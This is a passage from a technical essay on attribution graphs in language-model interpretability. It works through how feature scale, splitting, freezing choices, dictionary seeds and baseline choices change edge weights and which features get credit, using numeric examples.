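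| Double the scale of the source | 8 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| Double the scale of the target | 4 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| Split the source into two equal copies | 4 and 4 | 0.35 and 0.35 | 1.4 and 1.4 |

One can rescale a source feature by doubling its encoder vector, bias and threshold and halving its decoder vector. Its activation doubles and the virtual weight halves, so the edge, which is their product, stays the same. The virtual weight alone is therefore a meaningful measure of connection strength only if the features have a common scale.

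*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) notes that the standard training recipe for sparse autoencoders fixes each feature's scale by giving every decoder vector a length of 1. The loss that Ameisen and colleagues describe for their cross-layer transcoders has no such constraint. Its sparsity penalty depends on the activation multiplied by the length of the decoder vector, and rescaling a feature does not change this product.

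When the target is the feature with the doubled scale, its preactivation rises from 3.0 to 6.0 and every incoming edge doubles. Its effect on later nodes stays the same because its decoder vector is half as long. A weight of 5.6 into one feature is therefore not necessarily stronger than a weight of 2.8 into another. Dividing each edge by the sum of the target's incoming edges removes the ambiguity, because the source supplies 2.8/3.0, or 93%, of the preactivation at either scale. The influence scores used for pruning include a similar normalisation, so they don't depend on the target's scale. Credit for the logit is also unchanged, since 2.8 × 0.5 and 5.6 × 0.25 are both 1.4.

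Splitting is harder to correct. If the source is split into two copies, each with the original encoder and half the decoder, each copy receives half the credit. The total is still 2.8, but a reader who ranks individual nodes will find two moderately important features instead of one important feature.

This difference can change which features survive pruning. Suppose four features feed a logit directly and have 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% of the influence. Pruning keeps the first three to reach the default of 80%. If the first feature is split into four equal copies of 10% each, pruning keeps only two of the copies, along with the other three features, including the 15% feature it previously removed.

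Near copies of features are common in the transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues, though exact copies are unlikely because the penalty is higher for two half-strength features than for one full-strength feature. In the acronym example, three features are active on "Digital". They respond to the word in different cases and contexts but have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues combine such features into a supernode, a group whose members play the same role on the prompt. Adding up a supernode's edges recovers the credit that was split among its features.

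However, the grouping depends on judgement. They tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered all their cases. Feature splitting can also change which node appears on which prompt, rather than dividing credit within one graph. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Features tended to become more specific as the transcoder grew, so dictionary size affects whether two prompts appear to share a mechanism.

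### Freezing one factor of a product

Freezing also determines where credit goes. For example, the product y = uv equals 12 at u = 3 and v = 4.

| Factor held constant | Credit of u | Credit of v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, ordinary gradient | 12 | 12 |
| u | 0 | 12 |
| v | 12 | 0 |

Every row uses the same function and input, but the attributions depend on which factor the researcher freezes. A frozen factor receives no credit. If neither is frozen, gradient times input counts the product twice. The half rule corrects this by giving each factor half the product, which is 6.

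Freezing the attention weights but not the value vectors in an attribution graph is such a choice. Ameisen and colleagues defend it by separating two analyses, one that explains the output given the attention patterns and another that explains the patterns. This separation is useful, but the function the model computes does not determine it.

The linear attention networks of You and colleagues are an example. A network that computes (QKᵀ)V has an intermediate matrix, QKᵀ, that serves as an attention pattern, and freezing it assigns all the credit to the values. A network that computes Q(KᵀV) has no such matrix. A researcher might freeze the queries instead, which would let both keys and values receive credit. The two graphs would then differ even though the networks always produce the same output.

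Normalisation raises the same issue. Let y_1 = x_1/‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of the vector x. At x = (3, 4), the length is 5 and the output is 0.6. With the denominator frozen, x_1 gets 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and x_2 gets nothing. With the ordinary gradient, x_1 gets 0.384 and x_2 gets −0.384, because increasing x_2 lengthens the vector and reduces y_1. These credits sum to zero, since doubling both inputs would leave the output unchanged. The frozen version shows which input supplied the numerator of y_1, but it omits the effect each input has through the denominator.

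This omission may affect predictions about the real model. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features in both the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew over further layers. The changes differed much more in size than in direction, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing normalisation denominators are the cause.

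### Different dictionaries for one model

Rescaling, splitting and freezing all start from a given dictionary. Training a different dictionary on the same model changes the nodes, and therefore the edges.

Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer and per-layer transcoders with 10 million features each. The average path from a token to a logit was 2.3 edges long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph replaces it with features in layer 1.

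The shorter cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it may omit real steps. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other through several layers, which the cross-layer graph does not show. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful. The hand-built XOR network described earlier shows that such an omission is possible.

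Similar outputs do not show which graph is right. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on an image model, ViT-B/32, and substituted each kind for the model's MLPs. Classification results were very similar, although only the cross-layer transcoders have explicit connections between layers, and those connections come from their architecture.

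Two dictionaries can also differ even when their architecture and training data are identical. Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other run. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. In a dictionary of 32,000 features for an MLP in the much smaller Pythia-160M, 42% were shared. Many of the unshared features were still interpretable, so a sensible label is not evidence that a feature would reappear in another run.

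Overlap usually falls as dictionaries grow. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match across seeds fell from 91.8% in autoencoders with 512 features to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. The largest autoencoders had twice as many features active at a time, which also tends to reduce overlap.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* applies the same test to transcoders, comparing pairs trained on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differ only in their seed.

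| Features in the dictionary | Features shared with the other run | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 13.7% |

Even with the smallest dictionary, about 70% of the activations at this layer come from features with no close counterpart in the other run. An edge can appear in both graphs only if the features at both ends have counterparts. If 30% of activations matched at each of two layers, and matches at the two layers were independent, only about 9% of the pairs of active features would exist in both graphs.

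This estimate is probably too pessimistic for pruned graphs, because influential features seem to be more stable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionary was smaller and a match required only similar decoder vectors. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Removing these unstable features had little effect on the reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity.

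Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs span similar subspaces. The runs appear to choose different axes for the same region of activation space. This matters for edges, because the sum of the edges from a group of features depends only on the total vector they write:

sum over s of A(s to t) = e_t · J (sum over s of a_s d_s)

Suppose a group of features writes the vector (2, 2) and the target reads only the first coordinate. One dictionary has decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), with activations of 2 and 2, which gives edges of 2 and 0. Another has decoder vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), with activations of 2.8 and 0.4, which gives edges of 1.68 and 0.32. The individual edges differ, but they sum to 2 in both dictionaries. Edges between groups can therefore be more reproducible than edges between single features, if the target is the same and the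 groups cover the same subspace.

### Whether edges should depend on the implementation

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to explain a network's output in terms of its input, so the internal details were irrelevant to their purpose, but circuit researchers want to explain those details. Lange, one of the researchers behind the XOR example, points out that two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They would agree on every input, including inputs unlike their training data, but correct accounts of their circuits would differ. A method that satisfied the original axiom for whole circuits would have to give both models the same graph and could not distinguish the two algorithms.

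This is a good reason to reject the axiom in its original form, but it justifies only some of the variation described above. A graph should change when the model's algorithm changes, but not when a researcher trains a new transcoder for the same model with a different seed.

Separating the two in practice requires evidence about which features correspond to something in the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* finds that many of the reproducible features are close copies of individual MLP neurons, with similar encoder and decoder directions. In the 32,000-feature transcoder, 7,600 of the 9,800 shared features are of this kind. These neuron-like features account for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP's Jacobian. The cosine similarity is about 0.3 for both the full transcoder and the neuron-like features alone, but about 0.05 for the rest.

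Much of the remaining dictionary may depend on how the encoder was initialized. In a transcoder that keeps only the 64 largest activations, features unlike any neuron ended training with a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their random initial encoder vectors. Initializing the encoders at neuron directions instead raised the share of features resembling a neuron from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. The loss therefore does little to determine which of these dictionaries training produces. The evidence is less clear for JumpReLU transcoders, where most active features moved far from their initial vectors and many recurred across seeds without resembling neurons.

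Using the model's neurons as nodes would remove the dependence on a trained dictionary, but it would make the graph harder to interpret. For 1,500 two-word phrases, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* checked whether the best-matching unit activated most strongly on the phrase itself. This was true of 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. On a prompt asking for the translation of the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B activates three neurons that each respond to several concepts, while the transcoder has features specific to red. A researcher may reasonably prefer the transcoder's graph, even though it depends partly on the transcoder.

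A deeper objection to the reply is that a model may not have a single correct decomposition. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tests this on networks trained on simple Boolean functions and small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. In every case, several circuits reproduced the behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed causal tests of alignment with the same network. The paper considers a pragmatic alternative, under which an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or allow researchers to control it. Paulo and Belrose likewise recommend treating a dictionary as a useful decomposition rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. On this view, two different graphs of one prompt can both be acceptable if their predictions about interventions hold.

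### A weaker axiom for edges

The axiom can be adapted to edges by taking the features as given. If two local replacement models have the same features, with the same activations, encoder vectors and decoder vectors, and the same frozen linear map from each layer and position to each later one, then every edge must have the same weight in both.

The edge formula satisfies implementation invariance because it depends only on a_s, d_s, J and e_t. Its result also stays the same under a change of coordinates in the residual stream. The requirement is weak, but some methods fail it. If two attention heads carry the same vector with opposite signs, their contributions cancel in both J and the edge. A z⁺ rule applied head by head would keep the positive contribution and discard the negative one, so its result would depend on whether the model had this cancelling pair.

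Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) set a precedent for hidden units in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. They divide a network into two functions, f = g∘h, where h computes the activations of a chosen layer and g computes the output from them, and call this division a slice. A unit's influence is the derivative of g with respect to its activation, averaged over a chosen set of inputs. Their slice invariance axiom requires a unit to have the same influence in equivalent slices, so its influence can depend on the choice of slice but not on how g and h are implemented.

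Conductance, introduced in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), uses the chain rule to divide integrated gradients among the units of a hidden layer. The total for any layer equals the change in the output from the baseline, so it is the same for every equivalent network. But each unit's share also depends on which units the layer contains.

Slice influence differentiates through everything after the chosen layer, but an edge also depends on which parts of the model the researcher has frozen. If one researcher freezes the attention patterns and another does not, they can get different edges from the same model and dictionary, even though both satisfy the weaker axiom.

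## The zero baseline hidden in activation times gradient

The edge formula multiplies a source's activation by a virtual weight and never mentions a baseline. Writing one in, as a⁰_s, shows which baseline it uses:

A(s to t) = (a_s − a⁰_s) w(s to t)

The standard edge weight, a_s w(s to t), is the case where a⁰_s = 0, so each edge measures the source's effect relative to when it is inactive. In the running example, the source has an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of 0.7, which gives an edge of 2.8. The target's preactivation would fall by 2.8 if the source dropped to zero while the other sources, the attention patterns and the denominators kept their values.

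Sundararajan and colleagues point out that people also assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. The mathematics of integrated gradients comes from economic work on sharing the cost of a project, where the baseline is always zero and stands for participants who demand nothing. In an attribution graph, the meaning of zero depends on the type of node.

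Experiments that check a graph often compare the original activation with a value other than zero. When Ameisen and colleagues tested the acronym graph, they reversed the sign of each activation instead of setting it to zero. In the running example, changing the source's activation from 4 to −4 would lower the preactivation by 5.6, twice the edge weight, and would give the source a value that its JumpReLU can never produce. If the target responds in the predicted direction, the result supports the sign of the edge but not the choice of zero as the baseline.

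### What zero means for each type of node

| Source | State at zero | Whether the state occurs in normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | the feature is off | yes, on almost every token |
| Token embedding | nothing enters the residual stream at that position | no |
| Error node | the transcoder reproduces the MLP output exactly | hardly ever |
| MLP neuron | one value within the neuron's range | yes, but it has no special meaning |

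Setting a feature to zero puts it in the state it is in on almost every token. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token, so the average feature is active on about one token in 114,000. The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active, so the figure is about one in 128,000.

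The weight of an edge from a token's embedding node is measured against a baseline of all zeros, which is not the embedding of any token. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline isn't a valid input to a text model, whereas a black image is a valid input to an image model. They justify it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so the zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word. In their translation example, they kept the embeddings of the start and end markers and set only the others to zero.

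A zero baseline also gives each token credit for whatever all embeddings have in common. Suppose the part shared by all embeddings contributes 1.5 to a target, and the part specific to "Digital" contributes 0.3. The edge from "Digital" is then 1.8, but most other words in its place would have an edge of about 1.5. A large edge from an embedding may therefore show only that the target responds to the presence of a token at that position.

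Ge and colleagues reduce this problem by training a sparse autoencoder on the word embeddings. The sources are then embedding features, each of which can be inactive. GPT-2 also adds a vector for the token's position, which they keep as a separate node. A zero baseline for that node represents a token with no position, which is no more realistic than a token with no embedding.

**Error nodes.** An error node is zero when the transcoder's reconstruction equals the MLP's output. Its edge measures the effect of what the dictionary fails to reconstruct, which would differ with another transcoder for the same model. In practice the error is rarely close to zero. The normalised reconstruction error of the two dictionaries above was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

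Hanna and colleagues note that neurons are often nonzero, which makes it hard to tell when one is firing. A GELU neuron, for example, outputs zero when its preactivation is zero, and values down to about −0.17 when its preactivation is negative. Its output passes through zero with no clear change in what the neuron is doing. To compare neurons with transcoder features, Ameisen and colleagues gave neurons an off state by setting every activation below a chosen threshold to zero. For their graphs, they chose a threshold at which the neurons scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as the features in their smallest dictionaries.

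### What a transcoder outputs when nothing is active

With every feature at zero, the transcoder's output ŷ = W_dec a + b_dec reduces to the decoder bias b_dec. Training determines roughly what this bias is. The squared error is smallest when the errors average to zero, and the sparsity penalty does not involve the decoder bias, so the best value is

b_dec = average MLP output − average of W_dec a

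Suppose the MLP's output along some direction averages 0.9, and the features together contribute 0.2 of that on average. The decoder bias is then 0.7. A transcoder with no active features still writes 0.7 to the residual stream along that direction, so having no active features is a particular state of the model with a nonzero output.

Suppose that on one token the MLP's output in this direction is 3.0, of which the active features supply 2.1, the bias 0.7 and the error node 0.2. The features and the error node get credit for 2.3 in total, and no node gets credit for the bias's 0.7.

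Mazur and colleagues considered the alternative of moving the decoder bias into the error node, which would raise that node's part from 0.2 to 0.9. An error of zero would then mean that the features produce the entire output without the bias, rather than that the reconstruction is perfect.

Other designs change what the transcoder outputs when all its features are off. The transcoder of Ge and colleagues has no decoder bias, so this output is zero, and the constant 0.7 in the example would have to come from features or remain in the error. Lindsey and colleagues tested transcoders with a linear bypass. With all features off, these output the bias plus a linear function of the MLP's input, so the output varies from token to token.

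The baseline can even contain information about the prompt. FLUX.1 shifts the inputs to its MLPs by amounts it computes from the denoising step and a single vector that summarises the prompt. Mazur and colleagues include these shifts in the constant term of each target. The baseline therefore already includes some of the prompt's influence on a feature, and none of the prompt's tokens receives credit for it.

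### Moving the origin

The zero point of an activation is partly a matter of notation. Suppose the source in the running example has an average activation of 3, and a researcher records its activation relative to that average. The new activation is 4 − 3 = 1. To keep the transcoder's output unchanged, the researcher adds three times the source's decoder vector to the decoder bias, which then contributes an extra 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 to the target's preactivation.

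| Source measured from | Source value | Virtual weight | Edge | Other edges | Bias | Preactivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

All three rows describe the same computation, with the same virtual weight and preactivation, and differ only in how credit is divided between the source and the bias. If the average were 5, as in the last row, the edge would be negative because the source is less active than usual on this prompt. Shifting a source's origin therefore changes its outgoing edges, whereas rescaling the source does not, as the discussion of implementation invariance showed.

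Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, made this argument about the inputs of image classifiers. They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that values ran from −1 to 0, and built a second network whose first-layer biases cancel the shift:

b_2 = b_1 − w · m

Here w is the weight vector of a first-layer unit and m is the shift, which is −1 for every pixel. The two networks have the same weights and gradients, and the same activations from the first layer on. Both classify 98.3% of the digits correctly.

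Raw gradients gave identical heatmaps for the two networks, but gradient times input did not. A white pixel in a pen stroke has the value 1 in the first encoding and 0 in the second, so gradient times input can't give it any credit in the second. A black background pixel goes from 0 to −1, so it can receive credit only in the second. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero and LRP changed for the same reason. Integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline did not change, because the baseline shifted from 0 to −1 along with the data.

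A shift can vary from pixel to pixel. If a pixel has value x and gradient g, adding ŝ/g − x to it makes gradient times input return exactly ŝ, the attribution chosen for that pixel. Kindermans and colleagues used this to compute a shift from a hand-drawn cat, showing that a misleading heatmap can be forced without changing any prediction. The black baseline also failed under a checkerboard-shaped shift, because a uniformly dark image no longer corresponded to black in the original encoding.

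Implementation invariance does not rule out any of this, because the two networks produce the same output from different inputs and so are not equivalent. Kindermans and colleagues therefore proposed a separate axiom, input invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when the model cancels a shift in its input. The weaker axiom for edges has the same gap, since it takes the activations as given.

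### Why zero suits sparse features

Zero is a less arbitrary baseline for a transcoder feature than for a pixel. Black can be encoded as 0 or −1, and the network works equally well either way. A sparse feature's zero results from training, which penalises nonzero activations. Subtracting 3 from the source in the example would give it the value −3 on every token where it used to be off. The dictionary would still reconstruct the MLP's output but would no longer be sparse.

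The graph would lose its sparsity too. With the usual origin, an inactive feature has an edge of exactly zero to every target, whatever its virtual weights are, so the software can ignore it. With the shifted origin, the same feature would have an edge of −3 × 0.7 = −2.1. On a token with 88 active features, the graph would also need to include millions of inactive ones.

For most features, the choice between zero and the average hardly matters. Suppose a feature has activation a on a fraction p of tokens and zero on the rest. Its average is pa, so using the average as the baseline instead of zero multiplies the edge by 1 − p whenever the feature is on.

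| Share of tokens on which the feature is active | Average, if it is 4 when active | Edge from zero | Edge from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 114,000 | 0.00004 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 95% | 3.8 | 2.8 | 0.14 |

The shift argument is therefore a serious objection to attributions for pixels and embeddings, but it is almost irrelevant for a feature that is active on one token in 100,000. It becomes relevant again towards the bottom of the table.

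### Features that are nearly always on

A feature with the same activation on every token is equivalent to a bias. Suppose its activation is always 5 and its virtual weight to some target is 0.3, so its edge to that target is 1.5. Deleting the feature and adding 5 times its decoder vector to the decoder bias would leave the transcoder's output unchanged, but the edge would disappear. Training should favour the bias because it incurs no sparsity penalty.

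A feature that is always on but varies is harder to handle because a bias can't replace it. Suppose its activation ranges from 4 to 6. Lowering its encoder bias by 3 and adding 3 times its decoder vector to the decoder bias gives an equivalent feature that ranges from 1 to 3, provided its threshold is below 1. On a token where the original activation is 5, the new activation is 2, and the edge falls from 1.5 to 0.6.

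The sparsity penalty affects how firmly training settles this choice. Mazur and colleagues train their transcoders with a penalty proportional to the activation, so lowering the activation from 5 to 2 reduces the penalty by 60%. Training would push such a feature down until its lowest activations are near zero. Ameisen and colleagues use a penalty that levels off, tanh(c × decoder length × activation), where c is a constant. If c times the decoder length is 1, the penalty is about 1.00 at an activation of 5 and 0.96 at 2. In a transcoder with biases, this difference is too small to push training strongly toward either origin, although one makes the edge two and a half times as large.

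Some sparse features raise a similar problem because they are active on every prompt under study. Ameisen and colleagues mention "this is a math problem" features, which are active on their addition prompts. The off state is realistic for these features, since most text isn't arithmetic. Their edges show what would change if the prompt were not a math problem, but a researcher studying why the model answers 95 to 36 + 59 probably wants to know why it didn't answer 96. Ameisen and colleagues often leave these features out of their simplified diagrams as necessary but "boring". They suggest that future work could exclude features that are active on every prompt in a family, which amounts to choosing a baseline other than zero.

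### Baselines that disagree between layers

So far each source has had its baseline in isolation. A path through the graph uses several baselines, one at each layer, and they may not fit together. If F is the function from one layer's activations to the next, the baselines b_1 and b_2 of the two layers are consistent only if

F(b_1) = b_2

Averages usually fail this test. Suppose a ReLU unit's preactivation is −2 on half of all inputs and 2 on the other half. The average preactivation is 0, which the ReLU maps to 0, but the unit's average output is 1. Zero also fails if the function doesn't map zero to zero, as with a sigmoid, which maps it to 0.5.

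In an attribution graph, whether the two baselines agree depends on the bias term B_t, the target's preactivation when all its sources are zero. With B_t = −0.5 and a threshold of 1, the target is off when its sources are off, so the baselines agree. With B_t = 1.4, the target is on even when every source is off. Suppose the edges into this target add up to 0.6, so that its activation is 2.0, and its virtual weight to a logit is 0.5. Its outgoing edge is 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0, because the baseline for that edge is a target activation of 0. The target's sources account for only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of this. The other 0.7 is (1.4 − 0) × 0.5, because the target's activation is 1.4 when its sources are zero, while the outgoing edge uses a baseline of 0.

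*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) avoids the mismatch by folding the biases into the activations, so that every layer returns zero when its input is zero. The usual way to do this is to add a unit to each layer that always equals 1 and treat the bias as the weight from that unit. In the example, the constant unit would have an edge of 1.4 to the target, and the edges would add up to the full activation of 2.0.

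They then compute the edges between adjacent layers using integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. For ReLUs, the rewriting makes the integral unnecessary. Because there are no separate biases, moving the input in a straight line towards zero scales every preactivation by the same factor, so no ReLU switches on or off and the gradient stays constant. The result is activation times gradient, as in an attribution graph.

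This makes the baselines consistent, but only by setting the constant unit to zero, a value it never has when the network runs. The constant unit, whose value is the same on every input, now receives the credit that previously went to no node. The method also uses a dense set of directions instead of sparse features. It isolated relevant features in small networks trained on modular addition and image classification, but Bushnaq and colleagues report no substantial gain in interpretability on language models.

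Another solution is to choose a baseline only at the input and let the network compute the rest, as DeepLIFT does. The baselines then satisfy F(b_1) = b_2 at every layer, because the network computes each one from the one before. But most of them are no longer zero, so features that are inactive on the prompt but active at the baseline become sources with their own edges.

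## How the choice of baseline changes which features receive credit

The edge from source s to target t has weight (a_s − a⁰_s) w(s to t), where a_s is the source's activation, a⁰_s is its baseline activation and w(s to t) is the virtual weight. A standard attribution graph sets every baseline to zero. The baseline can instead be the source's average activation over a dataset, or its activation on a comparison prompt that differs from the original in some chosen respect. Papers on circuits also call the comparison prompt a counterfactual, corrupted or patch input. As long as the virtual weight stays fixed, the baseline affects an edge only through the difference a_s − a⁰_s.

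### Three sources and three baselines

Suppose a target has three sources, A, B and C, and no bias. On the prompt under study, A and B are active and C is off. On the comparison prompt, A has the same activation, B is off and C is active.

| | A | B | C | Target's preactivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.5 | |
| Activation on the prompt | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Activation on the comparison prompt | 5.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
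| Average activation | 4.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.78 |

Each preactivation is the sum of the activations times their weights. The three baselines give these edges:

| Baseline | Edge from A | Edge from B | Edge from C | Sum | Change in preactivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 − 0 |
| Comparison prompt | 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 − 1.0 |
| Average | 0.2 | 1.12 | 0.1 | 1.42 | 3.2 − 1.78 |

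Each of the three sets of edges sums to the change in preactivation from its baseline, so all three satisfy completeness. A bias would add the same amount to the preactivations at the input and at the baseline, so it would cancel. Completeness therefore gives no reason to prefer one baseline to another.

The ranking of the sources depends on the baseline. A is nearly always on, so it has the largest edge against zero, a small one against the average and none against the comparison prompt. B is usually off, so its edge hardly changes. C has no edge in a standard graph but accounts for almost half of the total against the comparison prompt. Pruning to 80% of the influence would keep A and B in the standard graph, and B and C with the comparison prompt as the baseline.

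These edges also predict the effects of different interventions. If the target has a threshold of 1.5, setting A to zero lowers the preactivation to 1.2 and turns the target off, while setting A to its value on the comparison prompt has no effect. Setting B alone to its comparison value lowers the preactivation to 2.0, and setting C alone lowers it to 2.2, so the target stays on. It turns off only if both are set to their comparison values, which lowers the preactivation to 1.0.

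For token embeddings, a comparison prompt is a better baseline than zero because a zero embedding is unrealistic. In the earlier example, the edge from "Digital" was 1.8, but almost any word would have contributed 1.5 of that. If the comparison prompt has a different word in that position, the shared 1.5 cancels. The embeddings of tokens that are the same in both prompts get no credit.

### The question that each baseline answers

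With a zero baseline, the edges show what raises or lowers the target's preactivation compared with a state in which every source is off. With an average baseline, they show what is unusual about the prompt being analyzed. With a comparison prompt as the baseline, they show why the target responds differently to the two prompts.

A feature can receive much credit under one baseline and little under another. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses a zero baseline to trace how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. It finds neurons related to Texas and others that promote capitals in general. On most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. If the baseline were instead a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing another city,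 this neuron would probably have a similar activation on both prompts and lose most of its credit. A small edge weight under that baseline is not evidence that the model could do without the feature.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the comparison input largely defines the task. One of their tasks, indirect object identification, uses sentences about Mary and John like those described earlier. If the comparison sentence replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right person over a random name, rather than simply producing the right name.

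Researchers can choose a baseline that isolates a particular influence on the model. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) compares prompts that contain feedback on an answer with the same questions without feedback. It multiplies each component's change in activation by the gradient of the log probability ratio between the right and wrong answers. Components that only process the question should change little and so receive little credit.

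A baseline can also differ from the input in a narrow way. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin et al., 2026) studies how protein language models fill in a hidden amino acid when the sequence contains a second copy of the same segment. The baseline replaces every amino acid in that second copy with its most likely evolutionary substitute, which breaks the exact match but keeps much of the biochemical similarity. A neuron that responds to a group of similar amino acids may therefore change less in activation and receive less credit than it would if the replacements were random.

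A mean baseline requires a choice of dataset. Suppose a "this is a math problem" feature has a virtual weight of 0.3 and an activation of 6.0 on every addition prompt and on one in 1,000 tokens of general text. Its edge is zero if the baseline is the mean over addition prompts and about 1.8 if the baseline is the mean over general text.

Circuit studies average over different things even when they all call the method mean ablation, which means replacing an activation with its average:

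- Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, average over sentences from the task, separately for each token position.
- *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) pools all token positions in 96 prompts.
- *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) averages over the final "=" token of 100 ordinary addition prompts.
- *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) averages over the comparison inputs of the task.

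An average may also be a value the feature never takes. If B's JumpReLU has a threshold of 1, B's activation is either 0 or above 1, so it can never equal its average of 0.1.

### Credit for features that are absent

Source C receives credit in the comparison because it is inactive on the prompt being explained. On the comparison prompt it lowers the target's preactivation by 1.0, so its absence accounts for 1.0 of the difference. A standard graph can't show this because it leaves out inactive features.

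*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in image classifiers. It says that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. This requires the concept to have a negative connection to the neuron, and something else to activate the neuron when the concept is missing. In the example, C has the negative connection, and A and B activate the target.

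A classifier might recognise an Irish setter partly by the absence of another breed's snout. A picture of a setter contains no such snout, so an attribution for that picture cannot highlight it. Hesse and colleagues therefore compute attributions for the "Irish setter" output on pictures of other breeds and look for negative values. They tested this on a small hand-built network in which left-to-right motion activates one output and right-to-left motion inhibits it. Standard attributions did not reveal the inhibition, but attributions on the other inputs did. They caution that a negative attribution can also be noise, so it does not prove that the network encodes an absence.

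The same method works for attribution graphs. In an ordinary zero-baseline graph of the comparison prompt, the edge from C to the target is 2.0 × (−0.5) = −1.0. With the same virtual weight on both prompts, C's credit for being absent is this number with the opposite sign:

(0 − a⁰_s) w(s to t) = −a⁰_s w(s to t)

The target's preactivation on the comparison prompt is 1.0. With a threshold of 1.5, the target is inactive there, so the researcher must add it to that graph by hand.

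Ameisen and colleagues used pairs of prompts to find suppressed features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt in a pair names a well-known person, such as Michael Jordan, and the other an invented one, "Michael Batkin". They examined the features active on at least one of the two prompts. For an unknown name, a "can't answer" feature may be active partly because no "known entity" feature suppresses it. An edge measured against the Michael Jordan prompt would give credit for that absence. They expect such pairs to be important in future circuit analysis, but they used them to choose which features to examine, and their edge formula still has a baseline of zero.

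When the baseline is a comparison prompt, only features active on at least one of the two prompts can have a nonzero edge. If both prompts have about the same number of active features, the comparison at most roughly doubles the number of feature nodes in the graph. With a mean baseline, almost every inactive feature in the dictionary can have a small edge. There are millions of these edges, so their total may be significant even if each one is negligible.

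### When attention differs between the two prompts

The example so far has used the same virtual weights for both prompts. In a real model, the weights depend on attention patterns and normalisation denominators, which usually differ between prompts. If w⁰ is the virtual weight on the comparison prompt, the change in one source's contribution is

a_s w − a⁰_s w⁰ = (a_s − a⁰_s) w + a⁰_s (w − w⁰)

The first term is the edge. The second is a remainder that no edge computed on one prompt can include, because it depends on the weights from both prompts. The target's constant term B_t can also differ between the prompts.

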